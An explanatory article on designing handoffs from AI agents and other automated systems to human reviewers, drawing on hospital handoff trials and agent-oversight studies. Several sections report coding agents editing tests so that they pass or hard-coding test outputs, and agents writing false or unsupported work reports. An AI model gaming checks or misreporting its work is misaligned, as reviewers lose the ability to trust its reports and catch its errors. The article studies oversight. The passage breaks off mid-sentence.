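# Designing handoffs from automated systems to human reviewers

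## What a review handoff is

A review handoff is everything an automated system gives a person, the reviewer, when it passes them a case to decide. The case may be a medical scan, a social media post, a bail file or a change to a computer program. Organisations use handoffs to keep people in control of automated work. The system handles most cases, and reviewers decide the ones that are doubtful or risky, or that the system is not allowed to decide.

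"Handoff" can also mean transferring a workload from one person to another, which is easy to confuse with a review handoff. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) defines messages that people can exchange with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or browsing the web. Under the protocol, an agent that meets conflicting evidence can decline to answer and give a reason such as "insufficient evidence", and the coordinating software then opens an escalation to a suitable person. The protocol also has a shift handoff, in which an operator going off duty transfers whole tasks to a colleague, along with their status and blockers. Only the escalation is a review handoff, because it requires somebody to judge a particular case.

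### Two starting positions

A reviewer can start from a stated question that comes with its evidence, or from a pile of records.

*Agentic Metacognition*, a design proposal from 2025, is near the second position. In it, a supervising agent notices that another agent is failing and passes the human operator the full chat history, the original request, any partial outputs and the state of the task at the moment of failure. It adds a written summary of the first agent's "thinking process" and of the reason for the handoff. The aim is to save anyone from having to start over. Apart from that summary, though, the operator is still left with reconstruction, which means finding out from raw records what happened and what needs a decision before judging it.

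A stated question looks more like the "verification points" that *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses to test monitoring programs on real coding sessions. Each verification point describes a consequential decision the agent made, its effect and the choice the user has to confirm, and includes the smallest set of records needed to support that description. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session makes a choice that risks deleting saved data that the user required it to keep. A reviewer who receives this verification point knows what to decide and opens the records only to check the description.

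Somebody still has to work out what the question is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that verification work moves rather than disappears when people stop supervising each step. They must set limits beforehand, then validate the result and repair unwanted effects afterwards.

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where automatic control ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. She observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

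She also noticed that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing (later researchers would call this situation awareness). Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation, so they act on minimum information until they have had time to check and think. A handoff has to give the reviewer the understanding that those operators gained by arriving early.

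### A payment test that passes

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test of its payment code. The test runs the code on a fixed input and fails if the result differs from an expected value that a developer had written. The agent takes 340 steps and changes 14 files. The test then passes because the agent changed the expected value instead of the code. A reviewer takes 25 minutes to read the whole session, a little over four seconds a step.

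Changing the test's expected value is the correct fix if the company changed its fees and nobody updated the test. If the fees are the same as before, the payment code may still compute a wrong amount, and the test no longer detects it. The test result is the same in both cases, so somebody has to check whether the fees changed.

Real coding agents sometimes cheat on tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by violating those instructions. On one set of realistic software tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. The Claude models in the study cheated mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognises the test input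 and returns the expected output. These rates are for 2025 models and are out of date. In *EvilGenie*, since revised with newer results, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also saw two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, explicitly game tests.

In ImpossibleBench, when Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option of stopping and flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. So at least some models cheated partly because they had no approved way to pass the problem to a person.

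### Five things that resemble a handoff

Automated systems already report their actions to people, mostly through alerts, traces, summaries, explanations and approval prompts. Each of these can be accurate and still leave the reviewer unable to decide.

An alert is a signal that something has happened. In March 1986 a Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, stopped during a treatment in Tyler, Texas, and its console displayed "Malfunction 54". Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that a sheet on the side of the machine listed the code as a "dose input 2" error, and that the centre had no other document explaining it. A technician from the manufacturer later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine stopped again with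 the same code. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, received a dose that later simulations estimated at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and died five months after the treatment.

The alert was correct but useless to the person who received it. It was also one of very many. According to *The Operator Interface*, a companion piece to the same investigation, a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. For the payment test, an equally correct and useless alert would be a line reading "test file changed".

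A trace is the step-by-step record of what an AI agent did and wrote. For the payment test, it is all 340 steps. The trace contains the answer, but *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that the reasoning traces some people propose storing for audits are usually too long for human review. A trace can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent. One participant had it order food online and believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, while the cart in the browser held two. Because part of any trace is the agent's own narration, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the text an agent writes, such as its plan and its report, from the log of the tool calls it executed.

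Whoever summarizes a trace chooses what to leave out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes waiting for acceptance into a project. The agent did merge the changes, pass 225 tests and push the result, and it reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated.

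Misreporting of this kind is not rare. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of a sample of 435 work reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent. The episodes came from 20,574 sessions, and the study classed 22.58% of the episodes as inaccurate self-reporting. Both studies draw on a common set of logs from January to April 2026, so the two figures are not independent, and newer agents may report more accurately. Still, Tang and colleagues found that misreporting grew as a share of problems while the overall rate of problems fell. A summary of the payment session could read "Fixed the failing payment test; all tests pass", and only the word "fixed" would be open to dispute.

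An explanation gives the reasons for a conclusion. In the material Yang and colleagues studied, one agent was investigating why a tool called Fractor had not printed its completion message. The agent explained that Fractor does not print the message in dry-run mode, which previews changes without making them. This was plausible, but the user then showed it was wrong by producing a dry run that contained the message. The agent in the payment case might likewise write that the old expected value was out of date. That could be true, but the statement is not evidence for it, and it comes from the same system that made the edit. A clear explanation also does not guarantee that the reviewer understands the case. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that finding an explanation clear is not enough to demonstrate understanding.

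An approval prompt is a request for a yes or a no. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts that request permission for a single action, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a study in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through the session. They caught it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic published this result in support of replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might do better. Even so, 13.6% is very low for an obviously dangerous command. Approval fatigue is one likely cause. The content of the request may be another,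 because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent lays out for approval. A plan gives a person something to disagree with, though people may also have stronger opinions about plans than about commands.

Giving the reviewer more buttons does not fix this. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical member of staff who sees an AI system's summary of a student's message and can approve, edit or refer it. By then the system has already interpreted the message, selected what seemed relevant and made one action the default. A reviewer shown a "Merge this change?" prompt after the payment session would be in the same position.

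### Reliance, precision and recall

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when a reviewer merges the payment change because the test passes. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring an output when it is right. For example, a reviewer who rejects every edit to a test's expected value will also reject the edits that a real fee change made necessary.

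A reviewer can accept a wrong output and dismiss a correct one within a minute. The operator in Tyler saw a dose display that wrongly showed 6 of 202 units delivered, along with a correct malfunction code. She relied on the display and disregarded the code. Nothing on the console gave her reason to do otherwise, so it makes little sense to treat reliance as a trait of the reviewer alone. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers often defended their choice by citing the agent's method. One of them wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable".

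Precision and recall measure how well a system selects cases for review. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really have the problem, and recall is the share of cases with the problem that the system flags. Yang and colleagues built a detector for false or unsupported claims in agents' reports. Its precision was 90.93%, and its recall was 86.98% of the faulty claims that human annotators had marked. The same underlying model, given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, reached 78.75% precision and 59.71% recall.

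A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the company flags every session that changes a test file. The rule catches the payment case. But *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,259 performance fixes by coding agents, found that agents changed a test file in 37% of them. Over half of those fixes only added new test cases, which is normally good practice. If payment work is at all similar, most of the sessions the rule flags will be honest work. The rule would also miss an agent that left the tests alone and wrote code to recognise them.

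### The four parts

A good handoff has four parts. It contains separate claims, each of which the reviewer can judge true or false on its own. It names the trigger, the signal or rule that caused the system to send the case to a person. It includes linked evidence, source material attached to a claim so that the reviewer can open the exact passage, record or change. These links depend on provenance, the record of where information came from. Finally, it lists the actions the reviewer can take and states the effect of each.

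A handoff can be complete without the system's verdict, which is its conclusion about the case. The verdict is not one of the four, and it is separate from the evidence for it.

Existing templates cover some of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a minimal package for an agent that gets stuck: the original goal word for word, a summary of progress, the reason for escalating with supporting evidence, the saved state from which work can resume, and suggested next steps labeled as suggestions. The package includes the trigger and evidence for it, but it only summarizes the work, without separate claims to check. The next steps are the agent's guess at what the person should do, without a fixed set of decisions and their effects.

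For the payment test, a reviewer who has only the session log starts with all four parts blank:

| Part of the handoff | What the reviewer needs from it | Payment test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | What exactly is there to judge? | (blank) |
| Trigger | Why did this session come to a person? | (blank) |
| Linked evidence | Where can the reviewer check each claim? | (blank) |
| Actions | What can the reviewer decide, and what happens then? | (blank) |

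## Reconstruction and how to measure what a handoff saves

### What the receiver has to rebuild

The operators who came into Bainbridge's control rooms early were building situation awareness. The usual model, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley (1995), has three levels: perceiving the facts, comprehending what they mean for the current goal, and projecting what will happen next. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these levels with a locked door. Someone taking over a task may perceive that the door is locked, comprehend that it blocks the way to a goal, and project that they will soon need a particular key.

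In the payment case, the facts are that the test's expected value was changed and the test then passed. Comprehension means understanding that the pass is not evidence that the code is right. Projection means seeing that customers may pay a wrong amount if the code is merged.

A complete list of facts supplies only the perception. The 340-step session log contains every fact about the agent's actions, but the reviewer still has to find the few steps that matter and work out their consequences. Bishop and colleagues point out that such a list adds work for the receiver, who must do the interpreting that the sender left out.

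A bare list can be enough when its readers already know what each item implies. Air traffic controllers, for example, use a handoff mnemonic called PRAWNS, which covers separate facts such as the runway in use and the barometric pressure. It works because every controller knows what a pressure reading implies. A person reviewing an agent's changes to unfamiliar code doesn't have that kind of background.

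Receivers may also skip reconstruction when it is slow. Bishop and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which junior doctors preparing for a handoff were more likely to rely on memory when patient information took longer to verify, and made more errors as a result.

### SBAR and I-PASS

Most of the evidence on structured handoffs comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses pass patients to colleagues at every change of shift. The receiver takes over all of the patient's care, while a human reviewer of an automated system decides one question, but both have to rebuild the situation from a secondhand account.

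SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The sender explains why they are calling, gives the relevant history, says what they think is wrong, and proposes what to do. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* tested an extended version for emergency doctors admitting patients to a ward. The situation part covered the reason for the call and the working diagnosis. The background part covered history, examination findings and test results. The assessment part covered the severity of the illness, the treatments so far, the patient's response to them, and how certain the doctor was about the diagnosis.

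The researchers compared 110 recorded handoffs from before the change with 110 from after it. Doctors gave the working diagnosis about 95% of the time in both periods. They stated the severity of the illness in 7.3% of handoffs before and 14.5% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Including a heading in a template evidently does not ensure that people fill it in.

I-PASS has five items, and the last of them is a task for the receiver. Each has a rough equivalent in the payment case:

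| I-PASS item | In a hospital | In the payment case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | The code sets what customers pay |
| Patient summary | Events before admission, course in hospital, current assessment and plans | What the company asked for and what the agent changed |
| Action list | Tasks to do, or a statement that there are none | Find out whether the fees changed |
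| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What to do if something goes wrong | If the fees did not change, restore the old value and repair the code |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the case and the sender corrects mistakes | The reviewer states what is in question before deciding |

The patient summary mostly supplies facts. Illness severity conveys what they mean, and the contingency plans project what may happen next, so I-PASS covers all three of Endsley's levels.

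*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the main trial of I-PASS, on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers recorded errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then recorded errors again during the same months a year later. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm that resulted from an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

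A larger follow-up ran in 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017 and included adult wards. Each hospital worked with outside mentors for 18 months, according to the final report, *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care* (Landrigan, 2024). The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always contained all five items rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 67%. Starmer and Spector report in the published abstract that major harms fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per person-year of work by the junior doctors, and minor harms from 17.5 to 9.3. Both fell by about 47%, although the abstract of Landrigan's report gives 42%.

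### What the hospital studies can show

In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed during the same months could also explain the result. Evidence from the nine-hospital trial partly addresses this problem. Adverse events that the investigators judged unpreventable hardly changed, going from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions. These events should have fallen too if the later patients had been healthier or the nurses had searched the records less thoroughly. However, this check depends on classifying the events correctly. Two doctors classified each event without knowing its period, and they agreed on whether it was preventable 72% of the time. The nurses who collected the data did know the period.

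The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the five items, because the hospitals introduced a two-hour workshop, role-play sessions, observation by senior doctors and a poster campaign as well. Any of these might have made the junior doctors more careful in general.

Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which may have been chance. So a hospital can transfer more of the right information without a measurable gain in safety.

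The 32-hospital study measured harm less rigorously. Its researchers asked junior doctors each month to estimate how many patients a bad handoff had harmed, rather than searching records, and 58.6% responded. Those doctors worked on wards that were promoting I-PASS, and people who believe in a programme may notice fewer of the harms it is meant to prevent. The 47% fall is therefore not stronger evidence than the 30% fall in the smaller trial.

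A randomised trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina found no benefit from a handoff programme. *Handoff Improvement and Adverse Event Reduction Programme Implementation in Paediatric Intensive Care Units in Argentina* (2021) used a stepped-wedge design. All units started without the programme and switched to it at different, randomly assigned times, so researchers could separate its effect from a general trend. Staff included more of the I-PASS items after the switch, but preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 patient days. The confidence interval ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a modest benefit remains possible.

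Other studies also find clearer effects on communication than on patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine handoff elements had improved after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly. NHS Scotland's *Handover communication* concludes that structured handoffs improve the quality and quantity of information, but the studies it reviewed reported no effect on outcomes such as mortality. Small studies can easily miss a change in rare events, so these findings are weak evidence against a benefit to patients.

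*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, weighed 13 primary studies, four of them randomised. It found moderate-certainty evidence that I-PASS improves patient outcomes and low-certainty evidence for SBAR. These ratings seem fair. I-PASS probably helps, but nobody knows which part of it produces the benefit.

### Scoring a handoff by the search it spares

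The hospital studies checked whether each item was present and counted harm to patients. Neither measure shows how much a particular handoff leaves the receiver to reconstruct. Bishop and colleagues devised a measure that does, at least for a simple game.

In the game, a player moves around a map that resembles a hospital floor and looks after five patients. Each patient needs something, such as a medicine from a storeroom or a message from a colleague in another room. Thirteen students played for ten minutes, with a memory game halfway through to distract them. They then had five minutes to write a report that would let someone else carry on. The game always left one unfinished task per patient.

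The researchers know the true state of the game, so they can check every statement in a report and estimate how it changes the receiver's search effort. For each patient, the receiver needs to know three things: where the patient is, what they need, and where to find what they need. Each has a maximum value, which is the effort of finding it out with no report. The units are estimates of search effort rather than literal steps. For example, finding out what a patient needs always counts as 30, which represents going to the room and asking.

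The report earns a credit between 0 and 1 for each item:

Cost saved = credit × maximum cost

A correct and exact statement earns 1, and a missing or false one earns 0. A vague statement about a place earns credit for the rooms it rules out:

Credit = 1 − (rooms still possible ÷ rooms in a blind search)

If only one room remains, the credit is 1. A vague statement about a need, such as "medicine" when the patient needs the gold medicine, earns 0.5. Saying nothing about a need earns full credit if the player has already met it, because the receiver has nothing left to find.

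Adding up the items for all the patients gives the residual cost, the work that the report leaves to the receiver:

Residual cost = total maximum cost − total cost saved

False statements carry a separate penalty. The scoring program checks every statement in the report, including those about things the receiver did not need to know, and charges each false one the search cost for its type:

Misinformation cost = sum of the search costs of all false statements

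Combined cost = residual cost + 3 × misinformation cost

Bishop and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by hand. They reasoned that a receiver who believes a false statement goes to the wrong place and then still has to start an uninformed search.

Suppose that one patient, Lily, is in one of five rooms and needs the gold medicine, which is in storeroom A. Let the maximum costs be 40 for finding her, 30 for learning what she needs and 20 for finding the medicine. A report contains three statements:

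| Statement | Accuracy | Maximum cost | Cost saved | Misinformation cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lily is in one of the two west rooms | Correct but vague | 40 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0 |
| She needs medicine | Correct but vague | 30 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0 |
| The gold medicine is in storeroom B | False | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | 90 | 39 | 20 |

The residual cost is 90 − 39 = 51, and the combined cost is 51 + 3 × 20 = 111. This report is worse than none, because the cost with no report would have been 90. Deleting the false sentence would lower the combined cost to 51.

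Anyone using the measure for review would first need to rethink the penalty for misinformation. In the game, a receiver who goes to the wrong storeroom soon finds that the medicine is not there. But a reviewer who believes a false statement that the fees changed merges the payment code and may never discover the mistake. Search time doesn't measure the harm from that wrong decision.

### Five reports on the same game

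Bishop and colleagues compared five kinds of report on each of the 13 unfinished games. One was the player's own. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote three from both the game's log and the player's report, and one from the log alone. The log recorded movements, pickups and deliveries but no dialogue, so only the player could report what a patient had asked for.

Asking a language model to summarize the two sources together can produce errors, because the sources may contradict each other, the log mixes old facts with current ones, and the model may add statements that neither source supports. A plain summary also doesn't show which source each statement came from, so the reader cannot tell a logged event from something the player misremembered.

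The alternative that Bishop and colleagues built reconciles the sources before the model writes anything:

1. Software turns the log and the player's report into short facts in a common format, such as "Lily is in room 1". A language model helps with the player's free text.
2. The software matches facts about the same person or thing. It marks each fact in the player's report as confirmed by the log, present only in the report, or in conflict with the log.
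3. Where the sources conflict, it keeps both versions and flags them.
4. It removes facts that later events have overtaken. If Lily needed a medicine and then received it, the need disappears.
5. The language model writes the report from the facts that remain.

The model wrote a selective version of the merged report, which covered only unfinished tasks and what the receiver needed for them, and an exhaustive version, which covered everything. The plain summary used the same sources and model as the selective version, with equivalent instructions, so a difference between those two should come from the reconciliation.

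| Report | Sources | Reconciled first? | Median combined cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player's own | Player's memory | No | 1,151 |
| Plain summary | Log and player's report | No | 773 |
| Merged, selective | Log and player's report | Yes | 370 |
| Merged, exhaustive | Log and player's report | Yes | 361 |
| Log only, selective | Log | Yes | 275 |

The selective merged report saved a median of 549 units of search, compared with 159 for the players' own reports. The plain summary saved about as much, but it repeated the players' mistakes and added new ones. It contained far more false information, with a median misinformation cost of 180, compared with 46 for the merged report.

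The exhaustive report contained more of the available facts than the selective one but saved no more search, and the extra facts mostly made it longer. The selective report saved 2.64 units per token (the unit of text a language model processes), compared with 1.56 for the exhaustive one.

Bishop and colleagues conclude that merging the sources preserves more useful information than either source alone. The merged report did save the most search, but the log-only report has the lowest combined cost in the table. It left out what only the players knew, along with their errors, so its median misinformation cost was zero. Bishop and colleagues treat the combined cost as descriptive only, since the ranking depends partly on the hand-picked weight of 3. A lower weight would favour the merged report. Whether to include an unverified account therefore depends on how much harm a false statement can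 do, which in review can be a lot.

The advantage over a plain summary also depends on the model. When Bishop and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6-terra, a much stronger model, the plain summary had a median combined cost of 203 and the merged report 233. The stronger model could evidently resolve the contradictions without the merged report. Reducing errors is therefore no longer a good reason to build the extra machinery for anyone with access to a current model. The remaining reason is that it lets a person inspect the reconciled facts and see where each came from.

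Nobody in the study received a report and continued a game from it, so the savings are estimates of what a hypothetical reader would save. A real reader might misread or distrust a report. The game also favoured the merged report in one respect, because the designers deliberately kept the dialogue out of the log.

The score also barely measures projection. About 35% of the clauses in the players' reports contained advice, such as which patient to deal with first, or general lessons about how the game worked. These clauses add nothing to the score, which measures how well a report conveys the state of the game. That is mainly Endsley's first level.

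### Keeping conflicts visible

Bishop and colleagues' software tracked every conflict, but the finished reports were ordinary prose that did not label the conflicts or show which statements rested on the player's memory alone. Bishop and colleagues suggest separating confirmed facts from unverified ones and listing the unresolved conflicts.

An AI agent's work also produces two accounts: the log of what it executed and the report it wrote. Suppose the payment agent reports that it corrected the fee calculation and left the tests alone. The log shows an edit to the test's expected value. A handoff could set this out as follows:

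- **Confirmed by both:** the payment test passes.
- **Only in the agent's report:** the fee calculation was wrong before.
- **In conflict:** the agent reports no changes to tests; the log records a change to an expected value.

The most useful line is the one that shows the conflict between the log and the agent's account, and a summary that included only one version would omit it. If the summary included only the log's version, the reviewer would learn about the edit but not that the agent had misreported it.

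Software should not automatically prefer the log, either. The game's log was correct by design, but real logs can be wrong, as the shopping-cart log was in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Keeping both versions lets the reviewer check the cart itself.

Removing outdated facts needs more care in review than in the game, because a player taking over needs only the current state, while a reviewer may also need the history. For example, if an agent deleted customer records and later restored them from an old backup, a description of the current state would look normal even though the records could be missing recent changes.

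### Transferred context and tested understanding

The receiver may not understand the case even when the handoff is accurate and marks every conflict. Zhu and colleagues looked at three customer-service products in which an AI agent passes a conversation to a person. Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables. Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary of what it tried. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full email thread. According to the product documentation, none of the three products checks whether the person understands what they received.

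This is probably fine for most customer-service cases. A representative who misunderstands a refund request can ask the customer, and the mistake is usually easy to fix. Companies may also train or supervise their staff in ways the product documentation does not cover. The gap matters more when the reviewer has nobody to ask and the decision is hard to reverse.

Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover" for teams that take over responsibility for a system. The receiving team has to explain the scope of what it is taking on, apply the relevant knowledge, find the right experts and identify open questions. Whoever runs the check records any gaps and arranges further explanation. Zhu and colleagues have not tested whether this works, and they warn that a successful readback does not establish full understanding, since people can repeat a statement without grasping it.

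The synthesis step in I-PASS is a much quicker check of the same kind, and hospitals have shown that people will do it. In the 32-hospital study, the share of spoken handoffs with a very good or excellent synthesis by the receiver rose from 47% to 78%, according to Landrigan. But no study cited here separates the effect of the synthesis step from that of the other four items.

A review handoff could include a similar check for decisions risky enough to justify the time, which matters more when other cases are waiting. For the payment case, a good question would be "What evidence would show that the new expected value is correct?" A reviewer who understands the problem would name the company's current fee schedule rather than answer that the test now passes. Asking the reviewer to repeat the summary would reveal little, because they could do that without understanding the problem.

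## Isolated claims: stating exactly what has to be judged

A reviewer who approves an agent's report as a whole makes several judgments at once, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the payment agent reports: "The expected fee in the payment test was out of date, so I corrected it, and all tests now pass." The reviewer can confirm from the session log that the agent changed the value and that the tests pass, but not that the old value was out of date or that the new one is correct. The decision depends on those last two claims, which are easy to miss because the agent mentions them in passing. Splitting the report into separate claims shows the reviewer each judgment they have to make.

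### Three tests for a claim

Most methods for splitting text into claims come from research on fact-checking AI-written answers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) defines an atomic claim as a statement of a single proposition that a checker can verify without the rest of the answer. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) adds that the claim should include enough information to be unambiguous.

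For a handoff, these definitions give three tests for a claim. It must state only one proposition, so that it cannot be half true. A reader must be able to understand it on its own. Someone must also be able to say in advance what finding would refute it.

Suppose the payment test checks the fee on a $100 domestic card payment, and the agent changed the expected fee from $2.90 to $3.20 on 1 October. Some ways of stating the claim work better than others:

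| Draft claim | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| The agent fixed the payment test | "Fixed" could describe a correct update or a cover-up, so it is unclear what would refute it |
| The old fee was out of date and the agent corrected it | Contains two propositions and does not name the fee |
| The new value is correct | Does not say which value, or correct by what standard |
| On 1 October, the company's fee for a $100 domestic card payment was $3.20 | None: the fee schedule for that date would confirm or refute it |

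The last claim may well be false, but it belongs in the handoff because the reviewer has to judge it, whether or not the system has evidence for it.

The date matters because a claim about fees can be true in September and false in October. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of the questions in their dataset had answers that could change over time, so they attached a reference date to every judgment. They also allowed a third answer besides "supported" and "refuted". Their annotators could not settle 29% of the claims, although nearly all of those came with possible sources.

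### From a long answer to a short list

Niwa and colleagues used a language model to split answers in five steps:

1. Split each sentence into atomic claims.
2. Replace pronouns and incomplete names with full ones.
3. Restore any time, cause or comparison that the sentence left out.
4. Add context, such as facts that the sentence presupposes.
5. Check that each claim is concrete and objectively verifiable, and revise it if not.

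After the first step shortens a claim, the next three lengthen it, and adding too much context can put a second fact back in. *Molecular Facts* (2024) tested two methods of adding context. The simpler one left 9.6% of claims with more than one fact when a shorter version would have stood alone, compared with 1.7% for the other method, SAFE.

The number of claims is the bigger difficulty. Niwa and colleagues obtained 1,913 claims from 170 answers, or about 11 per answer. Only a quarter directly answered the question, and most of the rest gave supplementary information. Having three professional annotators check a claim from scratch cost about $7.50, or roughly $85 per answer.

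A reviewer rarely has time for all of that, so a handoff should start with the claims that could change the decision. This is still necessary when claims are checked automatically. All six language models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. In the payment case, "the agent changed 14 files" is true and easy to check, but it does not show whether the fee is right.

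### Requirements, assumptions and missing information

Splitting an agent's report into separate claims captures only what the agent reported. The reviewer also needs to know about choices the agent made but did not report.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran into this problem in the first of three studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Twelve participants each had the agent run three tasks at the same time: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

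The pizza task went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the case of the miscounted shopping cart. The recipe task went wrong in five of ten attempts and the aquarium task in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family did not live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price.

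For their later studies, the researchers separated requirements from assumptions. A requirement is a condition that the result must meet, which somebody can usually write down before the work starts. For example, a search for a Friday train fare must show Friday trains. An assumption is a choice the agent made during the work that affects the result. By the third study, they also distinguished requirements that the evidence contradicts from those for which the agent found no evidence. A reviewer needs to check "the youth price is wrong" differently from "the agent found no youth price".

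A list for the payment case could contain one of each:

| Kind of claim | Payment case |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement | The payment code charges the fee that the company's schedule sets |
| Assumption | The old expected fee of $2.90 was out of date |
| Not found | The agent searched the project for a fee schedule and found none |

The item about the missing schedule may be the most useful, because it shows that the agent had no evidence for its assumption. An ordinary report of completed work would probably leave that item out.

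### Do reviewers catch more errors with a list?

In the second study, twelve people judged finished answers using three different displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions. The researchers made all the displays by hand, and the full trace was always available.

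| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The list did best, but the percentages for wrong answers are based on small counts. They work out to 15 of 23 caught with the list and 9 of 23 with the flowchart. Each display also had its own tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. People also spent longest with the list, which may explain some of its advantage.

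A real difference is still plausible, because people who accepted wrong answers often cited the agent's method, and a flowchart shows little else. One participant ranked the list first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays made the result seem more certain than it was.

The third study was a more careful comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with the standard trace and four with the trace plus requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant steps. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays and set a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

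| Measure | Standard trace | Trace plus list | Effect size (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference between the averages in units of standard deviation, and 0.8 or more counts as large. The intervals are very wide. Those for accuracy and time include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on either. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, by a small margin.

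The gain in accuracy amounts to only two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came from the correct answers, which participants wrongly rejected twice with the standard trace and never with the list. So the list may have saved time, but there is no sign that it helped participants catch more errors.

The marks beside the requirements may partly explain this result. The researchers filled in the list from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark next to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may have raised confidence, though they did not test a list without them. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the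 task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

### Claims that nobody listed

A list of claims can be accurate and still omit the one that matters. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. To write a complete list, somebody has to notice decisions that the agent never reported.

Sun and colleagues tested how well language models can do this. They built three datasets of 100 examples each:

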